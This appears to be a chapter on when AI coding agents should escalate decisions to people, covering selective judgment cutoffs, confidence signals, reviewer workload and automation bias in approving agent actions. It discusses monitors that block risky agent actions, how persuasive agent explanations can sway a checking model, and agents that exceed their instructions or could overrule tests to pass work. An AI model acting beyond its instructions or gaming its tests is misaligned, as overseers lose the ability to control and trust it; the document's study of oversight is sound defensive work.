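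## When and how to hand a case to a person

A harness can restore the shop's old version without any information about the shop's needs, but it can't decide whether to keep the order list's total if it slows the page, or tell whether another program still needs a column the worker is about to delete. Escalation hands such a case to a particular person, and the work stops until that person decides.

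With routine approval, the agent asks before every step of a certain kind, such as each command it runs, whether or not there is reason for doubt. An alert informs people without waiting for them. If the shop's monitoring reports that the order page has become 8% slower, the release continues even if nobody reads the message. An escalation that lets the work continue after an hour without a reply is therefore only an alert.

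Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a safer default. In auto mode, a model checks the coding agent's risky actions in place of the user and blocks those it considers dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and asks the user. If it can't ask, it ends the run.

### Reasons to escalate

| Trigger | Why more automatic work won't settle it | What the person decides |
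|---|---|---|
| The worker has used all its attempts | Later acceptances are more often wrong | Whether to change the task or the requirements |
| The specification allows two readings | The worker and the evaluator can only guess, and may guess alike | Which reading the shop wants |
| The worker disputes a test | A worker that can overrule tests can pass anything, and an evaluator that always prevails can force changes to correct code | Whether the test matches the specification |
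| A check is still indeterminate after reruns | There is no evidence about the change | Whether to repair the test setup, use another check or wait |
| The next action is irreversible | No rollback can correct a mistake | Whether to act at all |

Some ambiguities don't justify interrupting a person. If a question takes ten minutes of a developer's time and a wrong guess causes three hours of rework, the worker should ask when its chance of guessing wrong is above 10/180, or about 6%. Below that, it can choose an interpretation, record it and continue.

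Users of coding agents want interruptions at similar points. In a survey of 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Of 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

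### Deciding only the clear cases

An evaluator can also escalate cases it is unsure about. In selective judgment, the evaluator decides only the cases where its confidence reaches a cutoff and hands the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of cases it decides, and risk is the share of those decisions that are wrong. Raising the cutoff usually lowers both.

To set the cutoff, a team needs cases that people have already judged. Suppose the shop has 500 and wants a risk of at most 10%:

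| Cutoff | Cases decided | Coverage | Wrong verdicts | Observed risk | Upper limit on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 150 | 30% | 4 | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| 0.90 | 250 | 50% | 12 | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| 0.80 | 340 | 68% | 25 | 7.4% | 9.5% |
| 0.70 | 400 | 80% | 36 | 9.0% | 11.1% |

The upper limit in the last column allows for chance variation in the sample. If the true risk at a cutoff of 0.70 were 11.1%, a sample of 400 would still contain 36 or fewer errors one time in ten. The shop starts with the strictest cutoff, lowers it step by step, and keeps the last one before the upper limit exceeds 10%. It therefore chooses 0.80, although the observed risk at 0.70 is also below 10%.

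Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, prove that a cutoff chosen this way comes with a guarantee:

P(the verdict agrees with people, given confidence of at least λ) ≥ 1 − α

Here λ is the cutoff and α is the permitted risk. The statement holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of labelled cases. In the shop's example, α and δ are both 0.10.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on pairs of chatbot answers from which people had chosen the better one. GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of the pairs when it judged all of them. To reach a target of 85%, the researchers used a cascade, in which a small model judges first and passes uncertain cases to a stronger one. They measured each model's confidence by running it five times with different examples of human choices and averaging the probabilities it gave to each answer. The cascade decided 63% of the pairs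 and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random trials, compared with 54% for GPT-4 with a cutoff chosen from the observed risk alone.

Running each model five times made this version almost three times as expensive as having GPT-4 judge every pair once. With one run per model, the cascade cost a third less than GPT-4 and still decided 61% of the pairs.

The guarantee holds only if the labelled cases are a random sample of the cases the evaluator will judge. A new worker or a new type of task breaks that assumption. The method still met its target in more than 90% of trials when the answers came from models that were not in the labelled set, so it may tolerate moderate changes. The guarantee also covers only average agreement with people, so the evaluator could be much worse on payment code than on page layouts. The evaluator can also agree with people and still be wrong, because both may miss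 the same fault.

A gate needs a stricter target than these experiments used. If 95% of changes are right, accepting every change would satisfy a 10% error limit. The shop should therefore set a separate error limit for acceptances, well below the worker's error rate. Verifying a lower limit takes more labelled data. To show with 90% confidence that at most 1% of acceptances are wrong, the shop needs 230 labelled acceptances with no errors.

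The pairs that the models left undecided were also harder for people. In a sample labelled by several people, an average of 90% chose the majority answer on pairs the models decided, compared with 82% on pairs the models left undecided. A team can't assume that a single reviewer will settle such cases correctly.

Trying another kind of check before calling a person may help. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), uncertain cases went to a second mode of evaluation first. This let the evaluator decide more cases, and the observed error stayed within the target in every setup tested.

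### Which confidence signals work

Selective judgment depends on a score that separates right work from wrong. Researchers measure how well a score does this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

*What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) compared signals of correctness on 800 questions that GPT-4o-mini had turned into database queries. Only 45% of the queries returned the right result.

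| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 0.500 |
| The probability the model gave to its own query | 0.669 |
| Agreement among eight queries from the same model | 0.675 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.724 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.770 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 0.776 |
| GPT-4o and Claude combined | 0.822 |

Agreement among a model's own attempts is a weak signal because the model can repeat the same mistake in every attempt. Judges that compared the query with the question did better. The two strongest judges' scores had a correlation of only 0.43, so combining them helped. Richardson also asked GPT-4o-mini to review its own queries and state its confidence. The model reported at least 90% confidence in 99% of them, although only 47% were right. A harness should not use the worker's stated confidence to decide which cases to escalate.

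Even the better signals left most cases undecided. With a combined score and a permitted risk of 30%, the system answered 27% of new questions and got 24% of those wrong. With a more accurate worker, it could answer a much larger share.

In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) tested a signal that takes less compute. A second model reads the first model's answer, without generating any text, and assigns a probability to each word or part of a word. Their main measure is perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If an answer has four parts and the second model gives each a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.1. If the last part is instead a wrong date with a probability of 0.01, the perplexity rises to 3.4.

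On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the second model's surprise had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. On school mathematics problems, the figures were 0.62 and 0.58. The advantage disappeared when both models lacked the same knowledge. For one pair on trivia questions, the second model's surprise scored 0.42, worse than chance, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.85. When the second model solved the mathematics problems itself and the researchers compared the two models' answers, AUROC reached 0.90, but this took much more computation.

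These experiments used small or older models, and neither tested changes to a codebase. For a gate, they support treating disagreement between two capable evaluators as a reason to escalate. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both evaluators may miss the same kinds of error.

### How many cases people would receive

Suppose the shop's agents make 500 changes a day, of which 475 are right and 25 wrong. The evaluator accepts 95% of the right changes and 20% of the wrong ones, and every rejection goes to a person. People receive about 44 cases a day, 24 of which are right changes, while the evaluator accepts 5 wrong changes. At half an hour each, the cases take 22 hours a day, which requires almost four people reviewing for six hours each.

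| Situation | Right changes sent to people | Wrong changes sent to people | Hours a day | Wrong changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 24 | 20 | 22 | 5 |
| The evaluator rejects only 1% of right changes | 5 | 20 | 12 | 5 |
| The worker is right 98% of the time | 25 | 8 | 16 | 2 |

The better worker makes 60% fewer wrong changes but saves only a quarter of the review time, because most of the cases were already false rejections. Reducing false rejections saves more time, and replaying the reported failures would save six hours a day if it removed half of them. Without such measures, reviewers can get more cases than they can handle. In Sion and April's study, a gate blocked 8 of 15 correct programs. At that rate, the shop's reviewers would receive more than 250 correct changes a day.

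Sending rejections back to the worker first also shortens the queue, but it gives the evaluator more chances to accept a faulty change. Nobody sees the five accepted faults in any of these arrangements. Checking 20 randomly chosen accepted changes each day would take another ten hours and find a faulty one about every five days. This would catch few faults, but it would show whether the evaluator's false acceptance rate has changed.

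### What people do with the cases

The calculation assumes that reviewers decide correctly. That is doubtful because reviewers tend to trust an automated system's output instead of checking it (automation bias) and to accept familiar requests without reading them (habitual approval).

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of whether people approve permission prompts out of habit. An outside company had 1,053 paid testers work with the coding agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

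Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and the testers had less to lose in an artificial environment than in their own projects. The figure may therefore be too pessimistic, but the decline during a session is harder to explain that way. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who answered individual prompts did better, but still approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the task (96 of 238). If the shop's reviewers approved 40% of the wrong changes they received, 8 faults a day would reach customers in addition to the 5 the evaluator missed.

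Code reviewers' approval rates also change with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from agents. Over time, 52% approved a larger share of changes and 28% a smaller one. The increases don't prove carelessness, because the agents may have improved or reviewers may have learned which changes were safe. Median review time also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which doesn't suggest instant approval, though a longer queue could well explain the rise.

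Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%). This may be because they used agents more, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for that. Warnings about risk are therefore unlikely to be enough. Giving reviewers something concrete to examine may be more useful, since developers who inspected line-by-line changes approved destructive commands without close review less often. All these results are self-reported.

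Automation bias appears most clearly when reviewers lack knowledge. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. One developer said they usually had to trust the model when working with an unfamiliar library. Several treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, and one was more confident when two agents gave similar answers. An escalated case should therefore go to someone who knows the relevant part of the system, even if another developer is free sooner.

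According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users let the agent proceed without approving each action more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. They seem to save their attention for moments when something looks wrong. Escalation is also meant to save people's attention for such moments.

### What the person should receive

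A reviewer who has to reconstruct the case from a long log will either spend far more than half an hour on it or approve it unread. Here is a handover for the pagination change that failed three times because the order total slowed the page down:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Must the order list keep its total? |
| Requirements | Answer 95% of requests within 300 ms at 200 requests a second. Include the total number of orders in every response. |
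| Reproducible failure | Install version 3 in the test copy and request page one for a shop with 120 orders. Expected: a total of 120. Observed: no total. |
| What the worker tried | Version 1 counted the orders on each request (81% in time). Version 2 added an index (88%). Version 3 dropped the count (97%). |
| Present state | The harness has restored the checkpoint. The live shop still runs the old version, and no customer data has changed. |
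| Options | Store a running total, which nobody has tested yet. Remove the total, after checking which programs use it. Accept slower responses. |
| If nobody answers | The old version stays in use. |

The present state is easy to leave out, but the reviewer needs it to judge how urgent the case is. For an action that hasn't happened yet, the entry should describe its effect and whether the team could reverse it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents and files, and found that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain any instruction. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also recommends that prompts show whether an action is recoverable.

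The reviewer should see the evidence before any recommendation from the worker. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the model that checks its actions, so that a persuasive justification can't influence the verdict. On Anthropic's test of overeager actions, the checking model performed worse when it could read the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls. People may be just as easy to persuade, so the reviewer should be able to open the worker's account but shouldn't have to start with it.

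### Whether human review becomes a formality

Critics can reasonably argue that a person who approves nearly everything adds delay and a signature but no protection. The evidence mostly supports this argument for routine command prompts. Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, but the experiment with dangerous commands suggests that many people would approve harmful ones too.

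One reply is to ask people less often, and about matters that need their judgment. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Quality*, argues that human attention is scarce and that people should step in only when the automated checks break down. Anthropic's figures offer some support, since users who approve 97% of commands reject 39% of the agent's plans. Plans may contain more to object to, but the difference shows that people don't approve everything by reflex. A question such as whether to keep the order total is better still, because a person can't answer it by clicking "approve".

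Teams can also reduce repeated questions by recording the answers. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 developers at work, then studied online discussions, and found that developers turn guidance they keep repeating into instructions that agents can reuse. If the shop adds each answer to its specification, the next worker won't need to ask what "newest" means.

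Another reply is to give people smaller checks. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a reviewer who tests selected details of a claim and accepts it only if every test passes. Suppose each check exposes a false claim at least half the time, whatever happened in earlier checks, and the reviewer wrongly fails 2% of checks on a true claim. Five checks let through at most about 3% of false claims (0.5⁵) and accept 90% of true ones (0.98⁵). Ten checks let through at most 0.1% of false claims but accept only 82% of true ones, so more checking isn't always better, even if the reviewer doesn't get tired. The result is theoretical, and the accompanying simulations involved no people. It also requires a known chance of exposing a false claim, which the reviewer can get by picking orders at random from a full list but not by reading a summary.

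A model can reasonably replace routine human approval where it catches more problems than people do, but people are still needed. In an earlier test, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In these misses, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

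That advice is only useful if the reviewers are attentive. To measure this, the shop can add one change with a known fault to the review queue each day and record whether the reviewer finds it. After 50 cases, a catch rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The harness must keep a planted change from going live even if somebody approves it. If reviewers catch fewer faults late in the day, as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions, the shop should give each person fewer cases.
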